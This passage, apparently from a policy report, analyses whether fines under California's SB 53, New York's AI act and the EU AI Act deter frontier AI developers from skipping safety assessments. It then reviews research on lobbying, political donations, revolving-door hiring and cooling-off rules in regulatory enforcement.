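The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the probability of detection, so cuts to both compound. SB 53's maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, one of several changes that the California State Assembly analysis attributes to opponents' concerns. New York's maximums fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, Cooley reports. If the probability of detection in California also fell from one half to one quarter, say because the enforcement office lost staff, the expected penalty would drop from $5 million to $250,000, a twentieth of what it was. If a court then counted ten violations as one, the expected penalty would fall by another factor of ten.

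Different people set fines and enforcement budgets, often years apart. A legislator who votes for a lower fine may assume that regulators will catch most violations, while an official who later cuts the enforcement budget may assume that the fine is large enough to deter them. Neither needs to intend a twentyfold reduction in the expected penalty, but a company can get one by asking for a modest change to each.

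The size of the reduction still doesn't show how much behavior will change. In the worked example, California's cut would make no difference, because the expected penalty of $5 million was already far below the $100 million gain. The two changes together matter for violations that would gain a company between $250,000 and $5 million. The same proportional cuts would matter much more in the EU. If the maximum fell from 3% of turnover to 0.3%, and the detection probability from one half to one quarter, the expected penalty would drop from $300 million to $15 million, and a company that would have done the assessment would now skip it.

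### Losses beyond the fine

A defender of the state laws could object that the example sets L to zero. Both acts leave other legal claims in place, so someone injured by an AI model can still sue its developer under tort law, the law of compensation for harm. A broken promise in a published safety framework would be useful evidence in such a case. Under SB 53, the company in the example would comply if L were above $99.5 million. If skipping the assessment raised the chance of a $5 billion judgment by two percentage points, L would be $100 million and the company would do the assessment, but the fine would make up only about half a percent of the expected loss from skipping it.

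A company that skips an assessment owes nothing in tort unless someone gets hurt. The victims must then prove that the model caused their injuries, and New York's act expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Damages from the worst accidents would exceed everything the company owns. Because the company can't lose more than that, the prospect of even larger damages doesn't deter it further.

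Orders to stop selling a product can be much more expensive than fines. The company in the example takes in about $55 million a day, so an order that blocked a fifth of its sales would cost it $100 million in revenue in just over nine days. The Commission can issue such an order before opening formal proceedings if it makes an initial finding of a violation and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek injunctions and the deletion of a model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

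Bad publicity can add to the total if customers leave in protest, but customers can only punish violations they hear about. Incident reports in California and New York are confidential, so many violations would become public only if the attorney general sued or an employee talked.

SB 53's fine may deter some violations, but California relies almost entirely on lawsuits and reputation to deter those with a large payoff. That is a fair criticism of the law, because both work worst when a dangerous shortcut hasn't yet hurt anyone.

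### What heavy fines can discourage

Large fines have costs as well, partly because regulators make mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, include mistakes among the main extensions of Becker's theory. If the regulator wrongly fines a company that obeyed the rules with probability e, obeying is no longer free, and the condition for compliance becomes

(p − e) × F + L > G.

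Errors therefore weaken deterrence and also impose costs on honest companies. With e at 5% and a $600 million fine, the company in the example would expect to lose $30 million even if it did everything right. That is 0.15% of its revenue, which might persuade it to keep a marginal product out of Europe, but probably not a successful one. The burden could be heavier for a startup with €10 million in turnover, because the €15 million maximum applies to it. At the same error rate, it would expect to lose €750,000, or 7.5% of turnover, if the Commission imposed the full amount. The requirements of negligence and proportionality make that unlikely, though less so when the rules are vague.

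Heavy fines can also discourage companies from reporting their own violations, because a report raises the detection probability to nearly 100%. With a $400 million fine and a detection probability of one quarter, a company that stays silent pays $100 million on average, while one that reports pays $400 million. The usual remedy is a discount for self-reporting, which *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) covers. If the fine for a self-reported violation were slightly below $100 million, the company would report, and the violation would still cost it almost as much as before. The text of SB 53 includes no such discount, although a court could treat a prompt report as making the violation less severe.

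A discount on the fine doesn't stop companies from avoiding knowledge of risks. If a bad test result can later prove that a company knew its model was dangerous, its lawyers may advise running fewer tests or writing less down. This problem is more serious for AI than for, say, factory emissions, because much of what anyone knows about a new model comes from the developer's own tests. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring specific tests and fining companies for not running them, rather than for bad results.

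Finally, a law needs to reserve its largest fines for the worst violations. If the fine for filing a report late is as large as the fine for lying in it, a company that has already missed the deadline has little reason to be honest. Economists call this the problem of marginal deterrence. Both state laws let courts scale the penalty to the severity of the violation, but California caps the fine at $1 million for any violation, from a clerical lapse to a deliberate lie.

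### Other penalties

Legislators who don't want to raise the maximum fine can change other parts of the formula. Disgorgement, an order to give up the profit from a violation, makes a company that gets caught lose G as well as F. The condition becomes

p × (G + F) + L > G.

In the worked example, disgorgement alone would cost the company $50 million on average, so skipping the assessment would still be profitable. Without a fine, disgorgement deters only if detection is certain or L makes up the difference. But it reduces the necessary fine by exactly G, here from $200 million to $100 million. It also adjusts to the size of the gain, which a legislature cannot know in advance. A court would have to estimate that gain afterwards, which is hard because it depends on what the company would have earned if it had released the same model three months later. Ordering the company to delete the model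 avoids this calculation, but it could cost the company and its customers far more than the company gained from the violation.

A daily fine replaces F with a rate multiplied by the number of days. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a federal proposal with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate and a detection probability of one half, the expected fine would exceed the $100 million gain after 200 days. Unlike a fixed fine, a daily fine gives a company that has already broken the rule a reason to stop, because the total grows with delay. It works poorly for violations that are over in a day, unless the law treats them as continuing, for example by counting a skipped assessment as a violation until the company carries it out. The rate also matters. New York's existing daily penalty for large developers that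 fail to register is $1,000, or $365,000 a year. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payment", the EU's term for a sum that accumulates until a company obeys, but it spells out only a power to impose ordinary fines.

Personal liability can deter violations that a corporate fine would not, because the executive who decides to skip an assessment may receive a bonus for an early launch while the shareholders pay the fine. If her bonus is $3 million and the detection probability is one half, a personal fine of just over $6 million would deter her, though it is far smaller than the company's $100 million gain. A ban from senior jobs could also work. The company must not be able to reimburse her for a fine, or it becomes a corporate fine again. The threat might also fall mainly on the head of safety, who signs the documents, and make that job harder to fill. The California, New York and EU fines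 all apply to the developer.

Whistleblower awards raise p. Employees often know about a violation long before any regulator does, but reporting it can end a career, and an award helps make up for that. SB 53 forbids retaliation and lets a court make the developer pay the legal fees of an employee who wins a case, but it offers no award. New York's original act had a section protecting employees and contractors who reported dangers, but the 2026 amendments removed it.

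Whistleblower awards usually come out of the fine, so a low maximum fine also limits the award. In the worked example, an award of 30% of the fine could reach $180 million under the EU maximum and $300,000 under California's. The California award is less than many AI engineers earn in a year. If the award raised the probability of detection from one half to three quarters, the expected penalty would rise by $150 million in the EU and $250,000 in California.

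## Statistical studies of lobbying, donations and enforcement

Companies can use money to change the laws that bind them or how officials enforce those laws. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly in US data. They have found little evidence that donations to candidates change laws, and better evidence that politically active companies face lighter enforcement.

### Donations and laws

Government decisions can be worth billions of dollars to a company, yet companies give candidates very little. If donations reliably bought votes, companies should give far more. *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed earlier studies of legislators' votes and found that only one in four supported the idea that contributions buy votes.

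Donations can correlate with votes without influencing them. A senator from a farming state might vote for farm subsidies because her constituents want them, and farm companies might donate to her because they want her to stay in office. When Ansolabehere and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between legislators and between their constituencies, they found little remaining relationship between donations and votes.

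Recorded votes don't show how a bill was changed beforehand, though. A study of the final vote on SB 53, for example, would count every yes as a vote for regulation and miss the earlier cut to the maximum penalty. If lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, as Hall and Deardorff's model predicts, their influence will appear in amendments rather than in votes.

Share prices are a broader measure, because they should rise if investors expect a company to gain from any kind of favor, whether a law, a contract or a lenient regulator. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch used them in *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020) to test whether companies profit when the candidates they support win. US companies donate to federal candidates through political action committees (PACs), which can give each candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle. Fowler and colleagues compared companies whose PACs had backed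 narrow winners with those whose PACs had backed narrow losers. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should be alike in other respects. On average, the companies that had backed winners did not benefit.

Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used a similar method and got the opposite result. Shares in companies that had donated to winning candidates did 1.7% to 6.8% better than shares in companies that had donated to losing ones. But he used special elections, which fill seats that fall vacant early, and only 27 of these for Congress were close between 1980 and 2010. Estimates from so few elections can easily be far too high. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* also casts doubt on large returns. It found that share prices did not react to key campaign finance rulings that affected hundreds of millions of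 dollars of corporate giving.

This evidence covers only donations that the law keeps small. The Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo* notes that Fowler and colleagues had limited data from after *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that opened the way to super PACs. We can therefore infer little from their result about an AI company that gives a super PAC tens of millions of dollars. Their result also leaves out lobbying, which cost more than nine times as much as PAC donations in 1997 and 1998. Bombardini and Trebbi, in a survey of corporate money in US politics, identify two more channels, charitable giving and "dark money", which is political spending whose donors stay secret. A company that seems to give little may therefore be spending heavily in ways that researchers rarely measure.

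### Do politically active companies comply better?

A decision about one company's violation attracts less attention than a new law, and officials usually have wide discretion over it. A company that can't change a law might therefore still soften how it is enforced. But companies that lobby differ from companies that don't. They tend to be larger, and they may already be in trouble. They may also comply better, which would give regulators a good reason to leave them alone.

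In *Flexing Muscle*, Gordon and Hafer (2005) tested whether companies' political spending weakens enforcement in the US nuclear industry. In their model, a company donates partly to show its regulator that it is willing to fight decisions politically. The regulator inspects large donors less to avoid these fights, which lets those donors comply less. Gordon and Hafer compared Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspection data for 63 privately operated plants with the political spending of the plants' parent companies. As the model predicted, plants whose parent companies spent more on politics complied less, and the commission inspected them less.

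This is evidence that inspectors were not simply leaving the safest plants alone. It is weaker evidence that donations caused the leniency, because the parent companies chose how much to give. A company with aggressive managers might both donate more and resist its regulator more.

Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, studied all US commercial and savings banks and found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start an enforcement action against a bank that lobbied. The lobbying banks were also riskier and performed worse than their peers, so good behavior is unlikely to explain the difference.

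Lambert tried to account for the remaining differences between banks with instrumental variables, which affect whether a bank lobbies but have no other connection to enforcement. If banks that such a variable pushes toward lobbying also face fewer enforcement actions, lobbying is the likely cause. These variables are hard to find, and one that affects enforcement by another route will produce misleading results. In his summary for the Cato Institute, Lambert says the results fit capture better than the alternatives, but he does not rule out that banks lobby partly to supply information. An official who understands a bank's business better might reasonably decide not to punish it.

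### Do companies lobby because they are in trouble?

About half of the investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, involve companies that lobby, according to *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. That is more than double the rate of lobbying among companies in general. Research from the SFU Beedie School of Business found that chief executives' political donations jump in the first year of a company's misconduct, which looks more like a response to trouble than a long-standing interest in politics.

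If troubled companies are more likely to be politically active, then politically active companies would seem, in a simple comparison, to face more enforcement than others. This could hide the benefits of influence, which makes Lambert's finding of less enforcement more impressive.

The same behavior causes a different problem in studies that include only companies caught breaking the rules. *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2008 working paper, published in a finance journal in 2011) examined 205 large corporate frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Frauds went undetected for an average of 711 days at the 68 companies that lobbied, compared with 594 days at the 137 that didn't. A gap this large could arise by chance about one time in ten. The gap grew to about 300 days after Yu and Yu controlled for industry, company size and the ratio of market value to book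 value. Larger companies tended to get caught sooner, which had partly hidden the difference.

Lobbying may have delayed detection, but Yu and Yu counted a company as lobbying if it lobbied at any time during the period, so a company whose fraud lasted longer had more time to start lobbying. Companies in the sample also spent 29% more on lobbying in the years of their frauds than in other years. Executives may have been paying for protection, or the companies may have had more money to spend because fraud made their business look healthy.

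Yu and Yu also found that regulators were the first to detect 12% of the frauds at lobbying companies and 19% of those at other companies. Lobbying had no clear effect on detection by auditors, journalists or anyone else, which suggests that its influence, if any, was on government. However, the percentages represent only about eight and 26 cases, and the gap would have closed if regulators had been the first to detect five more frauds at lobbying companies. The study also leaves out frauds that nobody had detected by 2004. If lobbying hid some of those, its real effect was larger than the estimate.

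Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, studied long-term donations and lobbying, which are less likely to be a reaction to a sudden crisis. The International Business Times reported that she looked at companies that had corrected their published accounts between 1996 and 2006. Such corrections often prompt the SEC to act, so it had a reason to investigate every company in the group. A company that increased its PAC donations by $1 million over five years halved its probability of prosecution. Giving $1 million over five years at the legal limit per candidate means supporting about 40 candidates in every election cycle, so few companies could buy this much protection with PAC money.

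Correia also found that the SEC imposed lower penalties on the connected companies it did prosecute, and that donations to politicians with power over the SEC had the largest effects. A general tendency for careful companies to donate would not explain that pattern. But connected companies would deserve gentler treatment if their accounting errors were less often fraudulent than those of other companies.

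By contrast, Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, found that the SEC reviewed the accounts of connected companies more often, examined more issues and assigned more senior staff. They consider this inconsistent with capture. The findings do show that the SEC did not ignore connected companies, but a review letter is much less serious for a company than a prosecution, and an agency could ask connected companies many questions and still be reluctant to punish them. Frequent reviews might also catch errors early, leaving fewer to prosecute, which could explain Correia's findings without capture.

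Donations may protect individuals as well. *Negation of Sanctions* covers executives accused of fraud, who earned $3.2 million a year on average. An extra $10,000 in annual donations was associated with a fine about $60,000 lower and a ban from senior positions that was 53 days shorter. Executives who can give more can also hire better lawyers, so donations may not explain the whole difference.

### Close elections and air pollution

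The best attempt to isolate the effect of political connections is *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (Heitz, Wang and Wang, 2021), which examines how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced the Clean Air Act. Like Fowler and colleagues, Heitz, Wang and Wang used close elections, but they measured penalties instead of share prices. They took congressional elections between 1980 and 2010 that were decided by less than five percentage points, and calculated the share of each company's chosen candidates in these races who won. They then looked at enforcement in the following year, using 4,805 company-year observations.

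A narrow win by a company's candidate doesn't make the company larger, cleaner or less troubled, so the method deals with all three rival explanations, provided that luck decided the races. Heitz and colleagues also compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as their industry.

The EPA investigated companies about equally often whether the candidates they had backed won or lost. Air monitors within two miles of the companies' plants showed no clear difference in pollution, though monitors also pick up pollution from other sources and could miss a small difference. Yet companies whose candidates had won received fewer and smaller penalties. If all of a company's candidates won instead of losing, its fines would be about 13% lower. For a more typical difference in electoral luck, they would be 4.4% lower.

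The effect was larger when the winners were senior, held leadership posts or sat on committees that oversee the EPA or set its budget. It was also larger for companies that had given the most. A company's penalties rose again after a politician it had supported lost office.

These percentages are rough. Heitz and colleagues analyzed fines using logarithms, which can give unstable percentages when most values are zero, and the company received no penalty in nearly nine out of ten observations. When they repeated the analysis with special elections, the implied reduction in fines was about 59%. The large difference between this and the main estimate suggests that the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

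A close election also doesn't show what the donation itself achieved. Companies give to candidates they expect to be friendly, and Heitz and colleagues found that politicians with worse environmental voting records were more likely to receive money. Such a politician might press the EPA to be lenient with local factories whether or not their owners had donated. Spenkuch, one of Fowler's co-authors, raised the same problem about energy companies' donations to Donald Trump, telling Kellogg Insight (2017) that nobody knows "what would have happened if these corporations hadn't donated". The larger effect for big donors suggests that money matters, but big donors also differ from small ones in other ways.

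The finding that politically connected companies get lighter enforcement holds up fairly well against other explanations. It appears across several agencies, and better compliance doesn't seem to explain it. The narrower claim that donations or lobbying contracts buy this leniency is plausible but much less certain.

Lighter penalties are also consistent with share prices not rising, because the savings would be too small for investors in a large company to notice. The average company in the EPA data paid about $777,000 a year in penalties, so a 13% reduction would save it roughly $100,000.

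### Technology companies and mergers

The enforcement decisions that matter most to large technology companies are often about competition. Claire Liu and Jared Stanfield, writing in ProMarket, studied US mergers between 2000 and 2016 across all industries. Regulators were 17% less likely to challenge a merger if a director of the acquiring company had social or professional ties to the president. The pattern held under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Companies with ties to the president's opponents in primary elections were 9% more likely to face a challenge.

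Connected companies were about 7% more likely to attempt the kinds of merger that regulators usually challenge, such as those between rivals, so they weren't avoiding risky deals. But a company with well-connected directors may also have better lawyers, who know how to design a merger to survive review. Liu and Stanfield used close primaries to show that ties to the winner raise a company's share price, which is stronger evidence than their comparison of mergers. In March 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that lobbying plays no role in enforcement outcomes (Fortes 2026, *Lobbying doesn’t affect antitrust outcomes, US FTC's Ferguson, DOJ's Assefi say*).

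More recent evidence on technology companies consists mostly of counts. The consumer group Public Citizen found that at least 104 technology companies faced 143 federal investigations and enforcement actions at the start of President Trump's second term, and that the government later dropped or halted 47 of those cases. These companies, their executives and their investors had spent $1.2 billion on political causes, lobbying and payments to Trump's businesses.

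These numbers are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show that the spending worked. That would require knowing how many cases the government dropped against similar companies that had spent nothing. Many of the beneficiaries were cryptocurrency and financial technology companies, and some may have gained from a change of policy toward their whole industry. The industry's money may have helped cause that change, but a company that gave nothing would have benefited too.

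### How far the results apply to AI

Nobody will be able to run studies like these on frontier AI for a long time. Lambert had thousands of banks to compare, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and the largest all lobby, leaving almost no comparison group.

Suppose that regulators eventually confirm 12 violations, six by companies with strong political connections and six by companies without. They issue fines for five of the unconnected companies' violations and only two of the connected companies'. Even if connections made no difference and chance decided which seven violations led to fines, a gap at least this large would appear 24% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as Lambert's, researchers would need about 150 violations, assuming that regulators normally issued fines for half of them.

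Members of Congress can threaten a federal agency's budget, which is one reason Heitz and colleagues give for the EPA's leniency. That threat would be weaker against DIGIT, the New York office whose costs the large developers must pay. But the attorneys general of California and New York, who bring the cases, are elected and raise campaign money, so a company could donate directly to the official who decides whether to sue it. European Commission officials don't run for office, so the studies of donations hardly apply to them, although lobbying could still influence them.

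Political influence as strong as that found in other industries would change some companies' decisions but not others. In the earlier worked example, a developer could gain $100 million by skipping a safety assessment, and its expected penalty under the EU's maximum fine was $300 million. If political influence cut the detection probability by 44.7%, as in Lambert's study, the expected penalty would fall to $166 million and the company would still do the assessment. If the Commission usually imposed only half the maximum, the same cut would reduce the expected penalty from $150 million to $83 million, and the company would skip the assessment. Under SB 53, the company would skip it even without political influence.

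In the EPA and SEC studies, connected companies received at least as much scrutiny as others, and the apparent favoritism came when the agencies decided whether to punish them. A count of investigations could therefore make an AI regulator look tougher than it is. It would be more useful for the regulator to publish its reasons whenever it closes a case without a penalty. Heitz and colleagues suggest reducing discretion by having the law specify which violations lead to enforcement, or giving agencies longer-term funding to protect them from political pressure. Reducing discretion would be difficult in California and New York, where each developer writes its own safety framework, so two companies may never commit quite the same violation.

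## Studies of officials who move between government and industry

Politically connected companies tend to get lighter penalties, and one possible reason is that officials hope to work for them later. An official who plans to leave government can go easy on the companies she regulates to win their goodwill, or she can enforce the rules so skillfully that they want to hire her. Economists often call the first hypothesis "quid pro quo" and the second "regulatory schooling". The second incentive also has a drawback, because an official who sells her knowledge of the rules gains when the rules are complicated.

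### Patent examiners

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many leave after a few years for the law firms that file the applications. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners.

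Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical unit, so examiners couldn't pick easy cases from firms they liked. The lower figure also accounts for some examiners being more generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications.

Several other results make it unlikely that examiners simply admired a firm's work, approved its patents for that reason and then applied for a job there. Examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that did. They favored their future employers by 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and by only 7.4 points in weak years. They also granted more patents to firms near the colleges they had attended, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed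 at the patent office showed no such preference.

The public also lost out, because the patents that examiners granted to their future employers seem to have covered worse inventions. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. The same examiners seem to have done good work when no possible employer was involved, since the other patents they granted received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents did. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think the firms needed to offer anything, since an examiner may avoid annoying people she will soon ask for a job.

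Patent examiners mostly work alone, and busy supervisors tend to approve whatever they submit. An attorney general's decision to sue a frontier developer would involve many more people. A patent examiner is more like the technical employee who reads an incident report and decides whether anyone else needs to see it.

### Enforcement lawyers

Lawyers at the SEC seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether she charged the chief executive.

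On average, SEC lawyers who left for law firms had been no softer than the others, and those who joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher. Damages were 28% higher for a lawyer whose future firm was at the 75th percentile of specialization than for one whose firm was at the median. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also more likely. These may simply have been better lawyers, in which case the revolving door at least attracted people who enforced the law well. However, some measures showed weaker enforcement by lawyers who later joined specialist firms if they were based in Washington or if the firms employed many former SEC staff.

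deHaan and colleagues could study only cases that the SEC had filed. A lawyer who did a company a favor by dropping an investigation would not appear in their data at all.

Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, studied 1,053 federal prosecutors and 1,588 corporate defendants. Prosecutors who later went into private practice reached a lenient outcome, such as a dismissal or a deal to avoid prosecution, 37% of the time, compared with 30% for the rest. They also imposed smaller fines. The difference was clearest when a large law firm defended the company. Such firms can pay far more than the government does. A federal prosecutor with ten years' experience earns at most about $190,000, while an equity partner at a top firm earns about $1.9 million.

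Most of the extra leniency came from non-prosecution agreements, in which the government settles without taking a company to trial or obtaining a guilty plea. The two studies could therefore both be right, since a lawyer may be lenient when deciding how far to take a case and still fight hard once she has filed it. But Miller and Curry make no causal claim, and prosecutors' offices don't assign cases at random, so the prosecutors who later left may have received more cases that suited a settlement.

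### Bank regulators and the companies that hire them

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied about 34,000 career histories from a professional networking website and found that more regulators left for the private sector when and where enforcement was intense. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should leave for banks when enforcement is strict. The finding fits the schooling hypothesis, because a bank under pressure needs people who understand the rules. The evidence is indirect, since Lucca and colleagues counted how many regulators left but did not measure whether those who left had been the lenient ones. They also call their test somewhat "naïve".

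Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial companies that hired former regulators. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day of the announcement. That rise alone could mean that investors expected either favors or better management, but the companies then became safer. They borrowed less, and the company-specific part of their share-price volatility fell by about 7.5%. They also showed little sign of lower fines in the two years before or after the hire. The data included only public enforcement, so Shive and Forster conclude that any exchange of favors was "not flagrant".

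Agency heads also seem to follow the schooling pattern. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) studied the heads of 50 US federal agencies. Those who worked in the private sector both before and after leading an agency issued more rules and enforced them more strictly than other heads. An agency's record also depends on its budget and the president, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of career plans.

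Officials may be tough when potential employers can see their work and lenient when no outsider can, which would reconcile these results. A lawyer who wins a large public case can put it on her résumé. A patent examiner gains no recognition for rejecting a weak application, and a prosecutor gains little from a case she doesn't bring. If that is right, the confidential incident reports in California and New York are a weak point in enforcement. Nobody outside the office except the developer will know that an official pursued one diligently, and the developer may resent it.

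### What lobbyists' connections are worth

Former officials can also become lobbyists, and their clients may be paying for their contacts or their knowledge. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found a way to separate the two. They studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator and measured what happened to their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyist loses a powerful contact at that point but knows as much about tax law or the Senate's procedures as before.

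"Revolving Door Lobbyists" (2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator brought in 24% less revenue once that senator left office. The drop was immediate and long-lasting. In a 2010 column about an earlier draft, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues put the loss at 20%, or $177,000 a year. The remaining three-quarters of revenue isn't a measure of expertise, because most lobbyists know more than one politician and some of that revenue could come from their other connections.

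Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) asked in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* whether lobbyists stick to subjects or to people. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that politician tended to start lobbying on the new committee's issues. Connections explain this better than expertise does, since a health specialist would have little reason to start lobbying on defense. The study also found a group of lobbyists who were experts in their subjects, but clients paid a premium for connections more consistently than for expertise.

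Neither study shows that the connections changed any law, and clients who pay for access may get only meetings. An AI company that hires a well-connected former aide is still probably buying access, but one that hires a former government model evaluator may just want someone who can evaluate models.

### Moves between government and AI companies

The best-known European case is Cédric O, who was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. The next year he became a founding adviser to and shareholder in the French AI company Mistral. He campaigned publicly against strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act, which was then under negotiation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for these models instead of binding duties.

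The job move, the campaign and the French government's position are all on record, but it is much harder to show that O caused that position. France had an obvious interest in protecting a promising national company, whoever was advising it. Germany, which had its own AI developer, Aleph Alpha, took the same side even though O had not served in its government. The final law kept binding duties but exempted many open-source models from some of them, which suited Mistral. At most, O may have helped to win a partial concession.

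OpenAI hired Meghan Dorn as a lobbyist in 2024, after she had worked for US Senator Lindsey Graham for five years. Part of her value to OpenAI may be the people she knows, which would fit the research on Senate staff. But her hiring is not evidence that any legislator changed a vote or an amendment.

Elizabeth Kelly's move is closer to a patent examiner's. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, and she joined Anthropic in 2025. The institute signed testing agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, while she was director. A test like Tabakovic and Wollmann's would compare how the institute treated the two companies. No public evidence suggests that it treated Anthropic more gently. The institute also couldn't fine anyone or block a release, so it had fewer favors to give than an enforcement agency does.

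Several people moved from industry into government in 2025. Michael Kratsios, who had worked in the first Trump administration, left the AI company Scale AI to become director of the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with many AI investments. David Sacks advised the president on AI while remaining at his own venture capital firm, under waivers from federal conflict-of-interest law. All three joined an administration that opposed strict AI regulation. Their appointments don't by themselves show industry influence, because a president who already wanted light regulation would have picked people who agreed with him. Sacks's case is more directly concerning, because his firm could profit from policies he was working on while he was still in office.

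A private-sector background doesn't always make an official friendly to large companies. Mark Meador joined the Federal Trade Commission in April 2025 from an antitrust law firm he had co-founded. Earlier, as a Senate aide, he worked on legislation to break up Google's advertising business.

Government connections can stay valuable for years. In January 2026 Meta appointed Dina Powell McCormick as president and vice chairman, about eight years after she left her job as a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump White House. The appointment doesn't show whether any official has treated Meta differently since.

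The EU's AI Office has hired technology specialists on fixed-term contracts, which makes later moves into industry almost inevitable. Few other employers need people who can evaluate frontier models, and most that do are AI companies or organizations that work with them.

### Cooling-off rules

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a former official may not do certain kinds of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* lists several in US federal law. Former officials may never represent a private party in a specific matter that they worked on in government. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for one year, and very senior ones face a two-year ban. These rules mostly restrict contact with former colleagues, so they don't stop an official from taking a job at a company she regulated and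 advising it behind the scenes.

Officials will give up pay to avoid even these limits. The one-year ban applies only above a certain salary, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below the threshold at 33 agencies. They estimate that 49% of staff at these agencies respond to the incentive, accepting an average pay cut of $6,400. The exact figures are shaky, since a draft from three months earlier, *Closing the Revolving Door*, put them at 31% and $11,000. But the basic finding is convincing because salaries at the SEC, which was exempt from the ban until 2013, began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended.

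The SEC's change also offers a rare test of the two hypotheses. If lawyers enforced the law strictly to impress future employers, limiting those job prospects should have weakened enforcement. Instead, lawyers above the threshold became more active once the ban covered them. This result counts against the more reassuring findings of deHaan and colleagues about the same agency, although their cases date from 1990 to 2007 and cover only accounting violations.

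Congressional staff avoid their ban in the same way. Since 2007 Congress has more strictly enforced a one-year limit on lobbying contacts by former aides who earned at least 75% of a member's salary. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that aides then kept their pay below this threshold, especially in the Senate and on committees, where contacts are most valuable. One told an employer, "Don't give me this particular pay increase". Moving below the threshold raised an aide's chance of becoming a lobbyist by about two percentage points, from an average of 1.5% a year.

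Bruce Cain and Lee Drutman had earlier concluded that the ban worked, because aides it covered were less likely to become lobbyists within a year than aides who earned slightly too little to be covered. Wirsching's results suggest that part of this gap arose because future lobbyists arranged to be paid less to avoid the ban. Studies of state utility commissioners and state legislators found that cooling-off rules had little effect. An AI regulator could close this loophole by applying a similar ban to everyone who works on enforcement, whatever they earn.

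A stricter rule may also put people off joining. Kalmenovitz and colleagues built a model to estimate this trade-off for the federal government.

| Change in policy | Effect on leniency | Effect on the supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the one-year ban | Up 1.7% | Up 0.2% |
| Extend the ban to two years | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials | Down 50% | Down 4.1% |

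Longer bans reduce leniency very little in this model, partly because officials can stay below the salary threshold. Better supervision reduces it far more. For each 1% of staff that the government loses, supervision reduces leniency by about 12%, compared with about 4% for a longer ban. These figures come from simulations, and the model doesn't specify how an agency would double its chance of catching leniency.

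The loss of staff would probably be worse at an AI regulator than in the model, whose figures are averages over agencies where most employees have less tempting alternatives than AI researchers do. Even banking regulators have had trouble keeping staff. Lucca and colleagues estimate that 88% of regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Those with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than the rest. An agency the size of the EU's 36-person evaluation unit could lose much of its knowledge of a subject when one person resigns.

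How much a restriction on later employment harms an official depends on what it forbids. A ban on contacting former colleagues does little harm to an engineer whom a company wants for her technical skill, but a lot to someone it wants for her contacts. A ban on working for any AI developer for two years would hurt the engineer most, because her knowledge of current models would soon be out of date. A sensible rule for technical staff would therefore let them take the job but forbid them to contact their old office or work on the same cases. Officials would still have a reason to please a future employer, but a second official could review every decision to close a case, which would make quiet favors harder. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also argues against a single rule for all agencies, since the effects of the revolving door differ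 between them.

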